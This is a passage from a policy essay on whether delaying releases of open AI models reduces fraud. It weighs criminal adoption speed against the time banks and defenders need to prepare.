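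For much of fraud, even a six-month gap doesn't matter. Small open models were enough to beat a template in the German trial, and Anthropic's misuse cases mostly involved its less powerful models. Criminals who need a polite message in good Swahili or a fake delivery notice have had suitable open models for some time, and they will keep them whatever developers decide about the next release.

The gap matters more for tasks that open models can't yet do reliably, such as running a long scam without supervision or keeping thousands of accounts active. But a delay prevents harm only if the safeguards on closed models hold in the meantime and criminals are ready to use the new ability as soon as they get it. The cash-out community on the forum Dread took more than two years to mention AI. Where criminals take that long to adopt a tool, a three-month delay may not change when they start.

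A delay helps if defenders use it to prepare. Six months might be enough for a bank to tune its detection of scam payments against a new model, provided the bank has access to that model. It is probably too short to replace an identity check that relies on a photograph and a short video. Benchmarks don't measure fraud, so the true gap for a particular scam could be longer than three months or nonexistent.
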